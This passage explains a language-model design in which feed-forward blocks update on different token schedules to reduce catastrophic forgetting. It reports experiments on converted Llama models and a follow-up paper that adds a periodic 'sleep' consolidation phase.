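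Suppose three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. After 8,192 tokens, they have updated sixteen times, four times and once, respectively. The fast block adapts to recent text, while the slower ones may still hold knowledge that it has lost. Each block has its own weights and contributes directly to the output, whereas the slower variables in the beaker chain are hidden copies that pull on each working weight. The schedule is based on token counts, so the model needs no boundary signal.

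The researchers converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to this design, trained them on another 15 billion tokens, and tested them on three class-incremental text datasets with 150, 77 and 70 classes. The converted models were more accurate than EWC, than a method with a separate external learner, and than Llama models that had the same extra training but learned the classes only from examples in the prompt. The last comparison is the most useful for judging the design, because the two kinds of model differed mainly in whether their feed-forward blocks could update.

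In another test, the models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and translate them into English. When the languages came one after the other, the ordinary model lost almost everything it had gained from its prompt. A model with three additional levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately. Both tests used a sequence of tasks, but the update schedule didn't depend on that sequence.

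Removing the chain from a model that the researchers trained from scratch had only a modest effect on ordinary language tasks. Average accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent. The main case for the design therefore rests on the continual learning tests, and Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

One weakness is that the update times can coincide. In the example above, all three blocks change after 8,192 tokens, so none of them is certain to preserve the old knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that different update rates only postpone forgetting. It adds a periodic "sleep" phase in which the model activates new weights in a slower block and distills knowledge from the faster blocks into it. The model then consolidates at distinct times again, but these can follow a schedule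 instead of task boundaries.
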